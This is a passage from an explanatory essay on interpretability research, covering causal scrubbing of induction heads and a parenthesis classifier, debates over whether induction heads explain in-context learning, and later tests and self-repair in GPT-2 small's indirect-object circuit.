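Redwood's researchers used a two-layer, attention-only model with eight heads per layer. From the attention patterns, they identified two induction heads in the second layer and a previous-token head in the first. They measured the loss only on web text ending in a token after which induction tends to help the model predict the next token better than it could from that last token alone.

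On this text the intact model had a loss of 0.160. When the researchers ran the two induction heads on an unrelated text and the rest of the model on the original, the loss rose to 0.213. The difference of 0.053 is the induction heads' contribution, which an explanation of them has to recover.

Under the standard account, an induction head's values depend only on the token at their position, its keys only on what the previous-token head copies from one position back, and its queries only on the current token. Scrubbing everything else from the values recovered 90% of the gap. Doing the same for the keys recovered 79%, and for the queries 51%.

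With all three restrictions in place, the scrubbed model recovered 35% of the gap in loss, so the account explained $0.35 \times 0.053 \approx 0.019$ of it. The scrubbed model's loss was about $0.213 - 0.019 = 0.194$, closer to the loss with the induction heads fed the wrong text (0.213) than to the intact model's loss (0.160).

The team then relaxed the hypothesis step by step to find out what the standard account had left out.

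| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Refinement 1: average attention of the first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Refinement 2: last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Refinement 3: actual attention of four first-layer heads | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Refinement 4: simplified version of three of those heads | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

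Many first-layer heads attend partly to their own position, so they change how the model represents each token, in a fairly predictable way, before the induction heads read it. The first refinement adds this change to the hypothesis but takes the first-layer attention patterns from an unrelated text, so that only their typical effect remains. It also lets other first-layer heads that tend to attend to the previous position contribute to the keys.

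The second refinement lets the queries and keys depend on the last three tokens. An induction head can then respond more strongly when two tokens in a row match, as "D" and "urs" both do in the Dursley example.

The third deals with three first-layer heads that attend to every earlier copy of the current token. An attention pattern taken from another text makes them attend to the wrong positions. The score rose to 91% when the researchers exempted these heads and the previous-token head from scrubbing, but a hypothesis that exempts whole heads specifies little about what those heads do.

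The fourth hypothesis makes a more specific claim about the three heads. In the first layer, every copy of a token has the same vector, so attending to earlier copies gives the same result as attending to the current one. When computing the queries, Redwood replaced each head with a version that attends only to the current token, and took the difference between the two outputs from another text. It also restored the earlier restrictions on the keys. The score fell to 86%, but Redwood considered this the better explanation because it permits more swaps.

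The choice between 91% and 86% illustrates a general problem with the measure. A hypothesis in which everything is relevant permits no harmful swaps and scores 100%, so a score means little unless we also know how specific the hypothesis is. Redwood had no formal measure of specificity. The team also tried sorting positions by whether the previous-token head behaves typically there. Its behavior is atypical in "I've", for example, where it skips the apostrophe and attends to "I", and when the previous word is "a", where it attends two tokens back. This crude rule raised the total from 86% to 89%.

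### A parenthesis checker and a constant guess

For a second test, Redwood used a three-layer transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. It classified 99.99% of random strings correctly, with a loss of 0.0003. A balanced string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and each closing parenthesis comes after the opening one it matches. Earlier work by the team had suggested that two heads check the counts and a third checks the nesting.

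That hypothesis recovered 88%, but it was slightly wrong because the two counting heads also check whether the string starts with an opening parenthesis. The corrected hypothesis recovered 93%. The researchers remarked that they could not have known from the 88% that a correction was needed. The two versions differ only on strings with equal counts that start with a closing parenthesis, which are rare in the data. If a false feature almost always has the same value as the true one, most of the swaps it permits are harmless.

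A third hypothesis described in more detail how the heads get their information, including the claim that a first-layer head computes the proportion of open parentheses. This version combined activations from up to 51 inputs and recovered 72%.

One of the researchers later added an awkward fact in the comments. The 72% model has a loss of 1.22, whereas a program that ignores the string and always gives the same probability has a loss of 0.573, since 26% of the strings are balanced:

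$$-(0.26 \ln 0.26 + 0.74 \ln 0.74) \approx 0.573$$

The score of 72% is possible because the baseline was far worse than a constant guess. To get it, the team had shuffled the correct labels while leaving the model's answers alone. The model is extremely confident, so it pays heavily for each wrong answer, and the shuffled loss was 4.30. With the constant guess as the baseline, the same result would be

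$$\frac{0.573 - 1.22}{0.573 - 0.0003} \approx -113\%$$

The researcher argued that the scrubbed model remains very confident even where the swaps make it wrong, and that its answers still carry information. He expected that rescaling its confidence would bring the loss well below that of a constant guess. Another of the team's results supports this. A hypothesis that gave a detailed account of only the counting heads had a loss of 0.56, hardly better than a constant guess, but the scrubbed model still classified 87% of strings correctly, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced". The defence is reasonable, although another commenter objected that nobody else should be expected to care about such numbers without a very thorough justification.

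The baseline also affects the comparison between the slightly wrong hypothesis and the corrected one. Their losses were roughly 0.53 and 0.30. They score 88% and 93% when measured against shuffled labels, but less than 10% and nearly 50% when measured against a constant guess. The test barely penalised the false feature partly because measuring against shuffled labels compressed the difference.

Redwood chose shuffled labels because it wanted to explain why the model gives its answers, and without an explanation one would have to treat those answers as unrelated to the inputs. But scores from experiments with different baselines are not comparable, so the 86% for induction heads and the 88% for the parenthesis checker do not show that the two explanations are equally good.

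Buck Shlegeris, a Redwood researcher, wrote a few months after publication that he had been wrong to think he knew how to interpret the percentages. He would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct if it scored near 95%. With the lower scores, he couldn't tell whether the explanations were good enough for safety work or too incomplete to be useful. He proposed judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs that make the model fail.

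### False hypotheses that pass

Scrubbing can also give a false hypothesis a high score. The *Causal scrubbing* appendix describes a game in which a model is asked for the last bit of a scrambled number. In easy rounds, a right answer earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard rounds, a right answer earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. The model cannot work out the bit, so it guesses in easy rounds and answers "I don't know" in hard ones, averaging 0.25 points per round.

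To test the false hypothesis that the model can compute the right answer in hard rounds, the algorithm replaces each hard input with one for which the hypothesis predicts the same output. Half of the time, this is an easy input on which the model happens to output the bit that is correct in the hard round. The scrubbed model then appears to solve half of the hard rounds and averages about 2.6 points, ten times the original model's score, because the swaps supplied the correct answers.

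*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* reports tests of the method on small artificial programs whose true workings were known. In the first, a program added four digits in a certain order, and the researchers scrubbed it under a hypothesis for each of the 24 possible orders. As a good test should, scrubbing gave zero error for the correct hypothesis and larger errors for orders further from the true one.

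Other programs exposed a weakness that the researchers call cancellation. One program summed a list of numbers and wrongly added 2 to the result, so its error was always 2. The last number in each list was either 1 or −1. The false hypothesis was that the program ignored this number, so scrubbing swapped it at random. This removed the error in a quarter of cases, doubled it in another quarter and left it unchanged in the rest. The average error was still 2, and the false hypothesis recovered 100%.

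Cancellation is more likely when the model performs badly, because swaps can then correct some of its errors. Checking each example separately would have revealed the cancellation, and Redwood's researchers told the team they had started doing this. But neither average nor individual scores can distinguish two methods that always give the same answer. For example, if a hypothesis says only that part of a network sorts a list, scrubbing that part as a single unit cannot show which sorting method it uses.

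Responding in the comments to the complaint that causal scrubbing sets too high a bar for calling something a circuit, Redwood treated the scrubbed loss as a prediction that follows from the hypothesis. False hypotheses can make true predictions, so passing the test is only weak evidence for a hypothesis. Failing is harder to dismiss, because claiming that a part of the model is irrelevant implies that swapping it won't hurt performance. On this view, the 35% result for induction heads is stronger evidence than the 86% result.

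The appendix suggests a stricter procedure in which an opponent may add any detail to a hypothesis. If an addition changes the score considerably, the original hypothesis left out something important. This might help in cases like the parenthesis experiments, where splitting one set of inputs into separately swapped pieces raised a score from 77% to 84%, even though it made the hypothesis more demanding. The team concluded that the improvement was spurious because the extra mixing had diluted signals that the hypothesis did not explain. An opponent could have insisted on swapping the pieces together. Redwood did not solve the case in which the opponent divides the model in a way incompatible with the original hypothesis.

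### After causal scrubbing

Few researchers adopted causal scrubbing. In a January 2024 review, Shlegeris wrote that this was partly because it takes effort to implement and partly because it makes explanations look bad, which he thought was accurate. He considered its main contribution to be negative results, such as mediocre scores for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, and wrote that these results had led Redwood to give up interpretability research within months. Another commenter replied that people had used causal scrubbing with some success on toy models, and that published accounts of modular arithmetic had held up well.

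The idea behind causal scrubbing has held up better than the algorithm itself. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) developed a general theory of when a simple algorithm faithfully simplifies a network, and it covers causal scrubbing as one method among several. Geiger's experiments can also replace a value in the simple algorithm and the matching activation in the network, then check whether both outputs change in the same way. Causal scrubbing only checks that permitted swaps leave the network's performance unchanged.

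*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) turns the properties that a circuit should have into formal statistical tests. In two of the published circuits it examines, removing 20% of the connections had little effect on how well the circuit approximated the model. Causal scrubbing would not have detected these surplus parts, because including an irrelevant part doesn't lower a hypothesis's score.

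### How much of the standard account survives

The scrubbing result narrows the standard account, but less than one might conclude from the 35% figure. The largest single gain, from 35% to 62%, came mostly from allowing for how the first layer alters token representations. The induction heads could still be matching the same tokens as in the original account, only in altered form. Allowing for longer matches added another 14 points and does change the description of what the heads look for. In every version, the heads find an earlier occurrence and copy what followed it.

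Redwood tested a different network from the one Elhage and colleagues had described, so the result could not refute their description of their own model. When Redwood asked some of the researchers behind the later induction-heads paper to guess the standard account's score, their answers were roughly right. One of the researchers behind the original account wrote in an online discussion that the team had always expected some induction heads to match several tokens. He thought Redwood had refined the description of these heads without showing that they do unrelated things. But he accepted that, because of the software bug, his team had misunderstood the heads in their own two-layer model.

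The result does contradict a stronger claim that others drew from the original work, that the two-head circuit fully explains induction heads even in a small model. *Some common confusion about induction heads*, an essay by a researcher who had spent six months at Redwood, calls the circuit probably the best short description of these heads. The researcher did not know whether that description is mostly true but missing details, or covers only a small part of what the heads do.

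Later work supports the case for a more complicated mechanism. *How do induction heads actually work in transformers* considers how a head with limited capacity could match any token in the vocabulary with any successor. Two detailed proposals required surprisingly efficient compression, and neither fitted the behaviour of a two-layer transformer well in quick experiments. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much larger model, Saanum (2025) found that induction heads differ in how they handle a token that has occurred several times. Some give more weight to what followed its last occurrence, others to what followed its first, and some are influenced by the tokens that came before it.

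The essay on common confusions attributes much of the misunderstanding to the use of "induction head" for both a mechanism and a behavior. Elhage and colleagues described the mechanism in a small model. Later researchers, working on larger models, called a head an induction head if it attended to the right token and raised its logit on repeated random sequences. A head can do this without using the two-head mechanism. It may also do something else entirely on ordinary text, which the test would miss because random sequences contain almost no patterns except repetition.

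## Whether induction heads account for in-context learning

Much of the fame of induction heads comes from the claim that they explain in-context learning, a language model's ability to use what is in its prompt without any change to its weights. This is a bigger claim than the one about copying. "In-context learning" has two meanings, and much of the later disagreement comes from confusing them.

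Often it means few-shot learning, which is picking up a task from a few examples. Given "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Egypt:", a model answers "Cairo". It can also mean that a model predicts a text better the further it reads, because the names and phrases it has already seen help with the rest. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied this general improvement. They compared the average loss on the 50th and the 500th token of a text:

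$$\text{token-loss difference} = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

Yin and Steinhardt (2025) introduced the name in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* to distinguish this measure from few-shot accuracy. Olsson and colleagues called the measure the in-context learning score and subtracted in the opposite order.

### The 2022 hypothesis

Olsson and colleagues hypothesized that induction heads "might constitute the mechanism for the actual majority of all in-context ..." in large transformers. They proposed that the heads do more than copy text literally. The heads would also complete patterns by analogy, matching the current token to a similar earlier one and predicting something like what followed that earlier token. They called their evidence preliminary and indirect.

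"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022) reports results from 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters. It measures in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token of the context than at the 50th. Early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, this difference jumped from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and stayed there. A nat is a unit of loss, and a drop of 0.4 nats makes the right token about 1.5 times as probable. Induction heads appeared in the same window. One-layer models, which cannot form the two-head mechanism, showed neither change.

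The team then altered the attention layer so that each key could mix in the key from the previous position, which lets a single layer form an induction head. One-layer models now made the jump, and two-layer models made it earlier. In small models without MLPs, ablations showed that almost all of the token-loss difference came from induction heads. For its full-scale models, the team had only examples and no ablations. One head in a 40-layer model copied random sequences but also matched words across English, French and German. Another handled lines such as "March snake: 0", where the number depends on what types of word come before it, and put about 65% of its attention on the correct earlier lines.

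Olsson and colleagues rated how well each line of evidence supported the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning:

| Evidence | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and jump appear together | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Altered attention layer shifts both | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
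| Ablation of heads | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | None |
| Heads that match by analogy | None | None | Plausibility |
| Known mechanism | Weak, mechanistic | None | None |
| Similarity of small and large models | Not applicable | None | Analogy |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" acknowledges that induction heads may not explain the improvement in in-context learning that occurs as they form. Models might learn during that same period to combine heads across layers, which would make possible both induction heads and other mechanisms that contribute to the improvement. The mechanism behind in-context learning could also change later in training while the in-context learning score stayed the same.

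They found that after the jump, the score was about the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters. Few-shot ability improves greatly with size, so the score can't closely track it and shouldn't have been read as a measure of it.

### Function-vector heads

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Todd and colleagues described attention heads whose outputs encode the task, such as "name the capital", rather than a particular token to copy. To find these function-vector (FV) heads, researchers record a head's average output over many prompts for one task. They then shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task, and insert the head's average output. The head's score is the improvement in the right answer:

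$$S_{\text{FV}}(a) = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a^{\,t})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

Here $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt, $\bar a^{\,t}$ is the average output of head $a$ on task $t$, and $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the model's output for the right answer $y$.

Yin and Steinhardt compared function vector (FV) heads with induction heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters, taking the top 2% of heads on each score. In seven models no head was in both groups, and in the others the overlap was 5 to 15%. But the two scores were correlated. In most models, FV heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the induction score, and induction heads ranked about as high on the FV score.

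They then mean-ablated between 1 and 20% of heads and tested the models on 19 few-shot tasks with ten examples per prompt. Removing FV heads hurt performance more than removing induction heads, especially in larger models, though removing induction heads still hurt more than removing random ones. To find out whether the correlation explained this, they repeated the test but spared the top 2% of FV heads when removing induction heads, and vice versa. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads now did about as little harm as removing random heads, while removing FV heads still did considerable harm. The two kinds mattered about equally only in the smallest model.

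By contrast, removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more than removing FV heads did in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank as models grew.

The few-shot comparison is somewhat biased towards FV heads. They are scored by their effect on few-shot answers, so removing them would be expected to harm those answers, whereas induction heads are scored by their attention on random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt chose the heads on one set of tasks and tested them on another, which rules out heads that only suit the selection tasks but doesn't remove the bias. The finding that the remaining induction heads matter no more than random ones does not depend on this bias.

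### Ablations that found induction heads essential

Crosbie and Shutova had reached what looks like the opposite conclusion a year earlier, in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024). In one of their tasks, a model labels four letters "Foo" if they repeat a pair, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if they are random. With ten examples, Llama-3-8B got 91.3% right, compared with 50% for guessing. Mean-ablating the 1% of heads with the highest induction scores cut this to 59.7%, while ablating random heads from the same layers left it at 85.9%. In InternLM2-20B, a larger model, accuracy fell from 88.1% to 73.4%, compared with 86.9% when random heads were ablated.

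Ordinary language tasks gave similar results. When Llama-3-8B judged whether sentences were subjective, the same ablation removed 63.8% of the benefit it got from examples, while random ablation removed only 11.8%. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) also reports that removing more than three top induction heads from Llama-3.1-8B left it effectively unable to recognize patterns in ten-example prompts.

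The correlation between the two scores explains at least part of the conflict. Crosbie and Shutova did not measure FV scores, so some of the heads they removed may have mattered because they encoded the task. They tested whether the induction pattern was responsible by blocking the heads' attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens. On the letter task, this cut accuracy to 65.3%, almost as far as removing the heads. But those tokens included the labels, and *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* reports that the heads with the largest effects attend most strongly to the answers in the examples. The block could therefore have disabled FV heads too.

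The overlap also limits what Yin and Steinhardt can conclude, because their second test leaves intact any head that ranks in the top 2% on both scores, so it can't show which role makes such a head important. Some of the heads that Todd and colleagues found in GPT-J were induction heads. Others attended to the answers in few-shot prompts but did not show the induction pattern on random sequences, so a test on random tokens would miss them.

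### Copying an answer and producing a new one

The tasks also differ. In Crosbie and Shutova's experiments the right label is already in the prompt, whereas a model has to produce "Cairo" itself. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can learn to produce answers that aren't in the prompt without first becoming good at copying.

Researchers trained two models with 1 billion parameters on the same text. For one, called HAPAX, they ignored the loss on every token that an induction head could have predicted from an earlier pair of tokens, which was 31.7% of all tokens. HAPAX was 66% less accurate than the normal model at repeating random sequences. Only one of its 128 heads ever scored above 80% for induction, compared with 12 in the normal model. Ignoring the loss on the same number of randomly chosen tokens had almost no effect on copying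 over the first 5,000 training steps.

HAPAX still scored 19.5% with five examples on 34 tasks that call for a new answer, compared with 20.6% for the normal model. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the examples often contain the right one by chance. When the researchers excluded such examples, HAPAX scored 22.1% and the normal model 15.1%. The normal model's average on three sentence-level tasks fell from 39.2% to 4.7% with this change. Copying can evidently account for much of a model's apparent few-shot skill when the examples contain the answer, which fits Crosbie and Shutova's results.

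Absolute accuracy was low, and HAPAX retained some ability to copy. A pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

For tasks where the model does pick a label from the prompt, newer work supports the looser form of the 2022 hypothesis. Gao and Gao (2026) studied three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters labeling sentences with arbitrary words such as "foo" and "bar" in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*. In Qwen3-4B, about twenty heads in the middle layers write the class of each example sentence, such as "complaint", into the position of its label. At the end of the prompt, about ninety heads in higher layers attend to labels whose stored class matches the new sentence and copy them. Gao and Gao call these "in effect, induction heads keyed on a class".

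In Gao and Gao's patching experiments, replacing one example sentence with a sentence of the other class shifted the model's preference for the right label by 2.87 nats. Patching only the keys at the label positions in layers 21 to 29 reproduced 2.35 nats of that shift. Using a different sentence of the same class had almost no effect. Gao and Gao limit their account to two-class problems with short sentences and at most twelve examples. Two other heads compute the class of the new sentence, and Gao and Gao compare this signal to a function vector, so even here the two mechanisms may be parts of one circuit.

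Which mechanism a network learns can depend on its training data. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. With many chains, the network formed an induction head that looked up what had followed the current state earlier in the sequence. This method also worked for new chains. With few chains, the network pooled information from the whole sequence to identify the chain, then used transition probabilities stored in its weights. For numbers in between, the induction head formed first and the memorised solution later replaced it. The memorising circuit needs MLPs, and Olsson and colleagues' strongest evidence came from models without them.

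### A refutation or a change of definition

Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated Yin and Steinhardt's ablations on three new models at the 3-billion-parameter scale: a standard one, one enlarged during training by duplicating layers, and one that reuses a block of layers. In all three, removing FV heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while the reverse was true for the token-loss difference. For both measures, the models with duplicated or reused layers relied more on induction heads than the standard model did.

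Kapl and colleagues also measured the damage at each position in a text, which helps explain why the measures disagree. Beyond the first few tokens, the damage from removing FV heads largely levelled off, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing. The token-loss difference subtracts the loss at one position from the loss at another, so equal damage at both cancels out. If removing a head raises the loss by 0.3 nats at both the 50th and the 500th token, the measure doesn't change. In the standard model, removing FV heads did more harm than removing induction heads even late in the text.

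Olsson and colleagues defined in-context learning by loss, so the few-shot results do not refute their claims. Their causal result for small attention-only models stands. Measured by loss, later ablations also confirm that induction heads matter in models of several billion parameters. Whether they account for the majority of in-context learning there is still unproven, since they could contribute more than FV heads without contributing most of it. Even for copying, other components contribute. In Pythia-70M, a very small model, *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found that removing the MLP in the top induction head's layer damaged a copying score more than removing the head did (2.16 against 1.41).

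The results contradict the broader claim that induction heads, as identified on random sequences, drive few-shot learning in large models. The looser version, which lets the heads match by analogy, is harder to test. Gao and Gao's circuit fits this version well, but if "Cairo" counts as a loose copy of "Paris", almost any few-shot answer would fit too.

That broader claim did not follow from the 2022 evidence, though Olsson and colleagues made the inference easier by remarking that general loss correlates on average with performance on specific tasks. The claim still appears in the literature. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) credits Olsson and colleagues with arguing that induction heads are the primary mechanism of in-context learning, and cites Crosbie and Shutova's few-shot results as supporting evidence.

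The claim that induction heads account for in-context learning in large models extends causal evidence from small models, on the grounds that the heads form at about the same time as in-context learning improves. It then applies that evidence to a different sense of "in-context learning". Şahin and colleagues show that the timing is weak evidence. When they measured the token-loss difference only on tokens that copying could not predict, the sudden jump disappeared, even in the normal model. HAPAX never made the jump on ordinary text either, yet it learned to produce new answers at about the same stage of training.

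Researchers judging by timing would also have been misled about few-shot learning. In the Pythia models that Yin and Steinhardt followed through training, few-shot accuracy began to rise when induction heads appeared, around step 1,000 of 143,000. FV heads emerged only around step 16,000. Many began with high induction scores, so Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may help models learn the FV mechanism. But FV heads also formed in HAPAX, so they do not seem to require the usual burst of strong induction heads.

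## The circuit for indirect objects in GPT-2 small under later tests

Induction heads also belong to a larger circuit, where they help the model locate a word instead of copying it. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced the circuit that GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, uses to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. Miller and colleagues call this the most studied circuit in the literature on language models. Its scores in later tests range from 22% to 259%, mostly because the tests measured different things.

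Wang and colleagues built their prompts from 15 templates, filled with random names, places and objects. The model gave the right name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of 100,000 prompts, and the average difference across all the prompts was 3.56.

### Three steps and 26 heads

A simple algorithm is enough to solve the task, and Wang and colleagues claimed that the circuit implements it:

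1. Find all the names so far (John, Mary, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, each with a role at one position in the sentence. The "S" in "S-inhibition" stands for "subject".

| Type of head | Number | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came just before |
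| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", attend to the word after the first and signal the same thing |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the last word, pick up this signal and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | At the last word, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | At the last word, attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
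| Backup name mover | 8 | Do the name movers' job when those are disabled |

The team found the heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what one component sends to another. They then tested what each type of head does. When they simulated a name mover attending only to one name, that name had one of the five highest logits in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head.

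The evidence on the S-inhibition heads is stronger still. These heads pass on which name is repeated (the token signal) and where it first occurred (the position signal). By patching in their outputs from altered prompts, the team could scramble or invert each signal separately, and the results fitted a simple sum:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

Here $p$ is 1 when the position signal is intact and −1 when it is inverted. The token signal $t$ is 1 when intact, 0 for a random name and −1 when inverted. With both inverted, the formula gives −3.30 and the team measured −3.16, so the model now favored "John" almost as strongly as it had favored "Mary". This experiment shows that these heads control which name the model predicts, whereas an ablation could only have shown that the answer gets worse without them.

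Wang and colleagues acknowledge a large gap in their account. They studied only attention heads and left every MLP running. When they did knock out all the MLPs after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task.

### The 87% score and the paper's own warnings

To test the circuit, the researchers ablated everything else among the attention heads, including the circuit's own heads at positions where they have no assigned role. They replaced each activation with its average over prompts from the same template that contain three different names. Such an average still carries the grammar of the sentence and the fact that a name is due, but it no longer carries which name is repeated. The circuit's logit difference fell 0.46 short of the model's:

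$$1 - \frac{0.46}{3.56} \approx 87\%$$

Later papers cite this figure for the circuit's faithfulness, but Wang and colleagues themselves gave several reasons not to rely on it.

A simpler circuit with half as many heads came within 0.1 of the model on faithfulness. It had no backup or negative heads and fewer induction and duplicate-token heads. Judged on faithfulness alone, it would be preferable to the full circuit.

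Another concerns completeness. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits and either one is enough for the task. A researcher who finds one of them will measure perfect faithfulness and still have only half of the explanation. Removing the same heads from circuit and model exposes the omission. If $F$ is the average logit difference, $C$ the circuit, $M$ the model and $K$ the set of removed heads, then

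$$\text{incompleteness} = |F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

This score should be small for every choice of $K$. There are too many sets to test them all, so the researchers tested a sample. The scores were small for random sets and for whole types of head. A greedy search, which builds up a set head by head to make the score as large as possible, then found sets with scores of up to 3.09. That is 87% of the model's original logit difference, so removing those heads affected the circuit and the model very differently. The sets mixed heads of several types, and the researchers could not say what they had in common. The simpler circuit did about as badly in the greedy search and also failed on random sets, which is the main argument for the full version.

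The paper's third criterion, minimality, requires that the circuit contain no unnecessary heads. For each head, the team looked for a set of other heads whose removal would make that head affect the circuit's performance. Every head passed, but some contributed as little as 1% of the original logit difference.

Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once to see whether they had missed any, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads that had contributed little before now increased the model's preference for the correct name. The researchers kept the eight with the largest effects, a cutoff they called arbitrary, and named them backup name movers. Only four of the eight closely resemble the regular ones. The researchers guessed that the model had learned this robustness from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network.

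### Backups, brakes and rescaling

Researchers now call this compensation self-repair, and it matters well beyond this circuit because most circuit searches rely on ablation. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it by comparing what a head writes directly towards the correct next token with what the model loses when the head goes:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

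If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, other parts of the model have made up the remaining 0.3, an effect called self-repair. Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on ordinary text in models of up to 7 billion parameters. They found self-repair in the later layers of every model, but it was usually incomplete and varied enormously from one token to the next.

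When a head is removed, some of the compensation comes from LayerNorm rather than from backup heads. LayerNorm rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the transformer computes its logits. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the rescaling amplifies everything that remains. By a rough estimate, this alone made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers.

Another part of the recovery comes from reduced suppression. The negative name movers lower the logit of a name that earlier heads have already promoted. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports an experiment in which researchers replaced only what these heads receive from the name movers. The extra attention the negative heads paid to "Mary" over "John" then fell to 0.08 for one head and 0.0006 for the other. When a researcher disables the name movers, the negative heads have less to suppress, so the logit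 of "Mary" recovers even if no other head starts copying it.

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, think it does, and that much of what looks like a backup switching on is a brake of this kind. Instead of deleting a signal outright, they turned it down in steps, from its normal strength ($\lambda = 1$) through neutral ($\lambda = 0$) to the signal for the opposite answer ($\lambda = -1$). A backup that switches on should do nothing until the signal is weak enough and then jump. What they mostly saw was a straight line:

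$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

$E$ is the component's contribution to the answer, "own" is the part that does not depend on the signal, and a negative $\gamma$ means the component always opposes the signal. Seven of the ten heads they could test in the indirect-object circuit followed this line, all with a negative $\gamma$. Most of their evidence comes from a different task, in which four larger models judged statements true or false. They also note that other smooth curves would fit their data.

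Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, keep the older account of dormant backups and offer a way to find them. They rank each head by how much more its removal matters once the name movers are gone. This ranking recovered the eight known backups with a score of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. Adding the selected heads to an incomplete version of the circuit cut its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24. These results don't settle the dispute, because a head on Ahmad and colleagues' straight line can also be near zero in the intact model and rise when the signal disappears.

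*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), which describes removing ten heads from Pythia-410M one after another, complicates both positions. The response of the backup heads grew as the suppression faded. But cutting only the direct input from the removed heads to the backup heads did not reproduce that response, so the backup heads were responding to something that reached them by another route.

Partial self-repair is tolerable for most circuit searches. Rushing and Nanda point out that a search only has to separate important heads from unimportant ones, and a very important head still looks important when its measured effect is halved. The name movers are an exception, because ablating all three together lowered the score by only 5%. Someone who looked only at the score could have concluded that these heads hardly matter.

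### Swapping along the circuit's own paths

Alexandre Variengien, one of the circuit's discoverers, later tested it with causal scrubbing, which swaps in activations from other prompts wherever this should make no difference under the hypothesis. He first let the MLPs pass information freely, as the original paper had, and the scrubbed model kept a logit difference of 1.85, about 50% of the original. When he specified in more detail which paths through the MLPs counted, and allowed only direct interactions between the heads in the circuit, it kept 0.83, or 22%.

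He gave two reasons why these scores are so much lower than 87%. Replacing activations with those from another prompt does more damage here than replacing them with averages. Scrubbing also restricts the paths information can take, whereas the original test only restricted which heads were active. In that test, an induction head's output could still reach a name mover directly through the residual stream, even though the circuit diagram has no such connection.

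The measurements also varied widely across prompts, with a standard deviation of 2.1 in both experiments, more than either average. Variengien suspected that different names trigger different structures in the model. He thought less of the explanation than before, but did not consider the scores low enough to cast serious doubt on the paper's claims. His best guess was that the circuit is one of the best small sets of paths for describing how the model does the task, but that many other paths also matter and nobody knows how to describe them briefly.

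That reading seems fair. The second experiment tested a more detailed hypothesis than the original paper proposed, so its 22% is weak evidence against the paper. The 50% is more damaging because it comes from testing the published diagram.

### One circuit, many scores

Miller and colleagues repeated the original test with varied details. Wang and colleagues had described connections between heads but ablated whole heads. When Miller's team ablated connections instead, the scores rose substantially. Scores were lower when the team replaced activations with resampled ones rather than averages, and when it ignored the positions at which the heads are supposed to act. The variant closest to the published hypothesis, which defined the circuit as specific connections at specific positions, had a median score well over 100%, meaning that the circuit alone usually scored higher than the full model.

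Smaller details also affected the score. Using more prompts to compute the averages raised it, and so did using only sentences that mention the subject first.

Some of these choices amount to asking different questions about the model. Zero ablation removes the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit has to include the parts that work this out. Averaging over similar prompts keeps that information. Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts defines a correct circuit only once the researcher also specifies the ablation. They don't consider every choice arbitrary, though, and say that researchers who describe a circuit as a set of connections should test those connections.

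The average also conceals a great deal. Here are two prompts with invented numbers, the second of which the model gets wrong:

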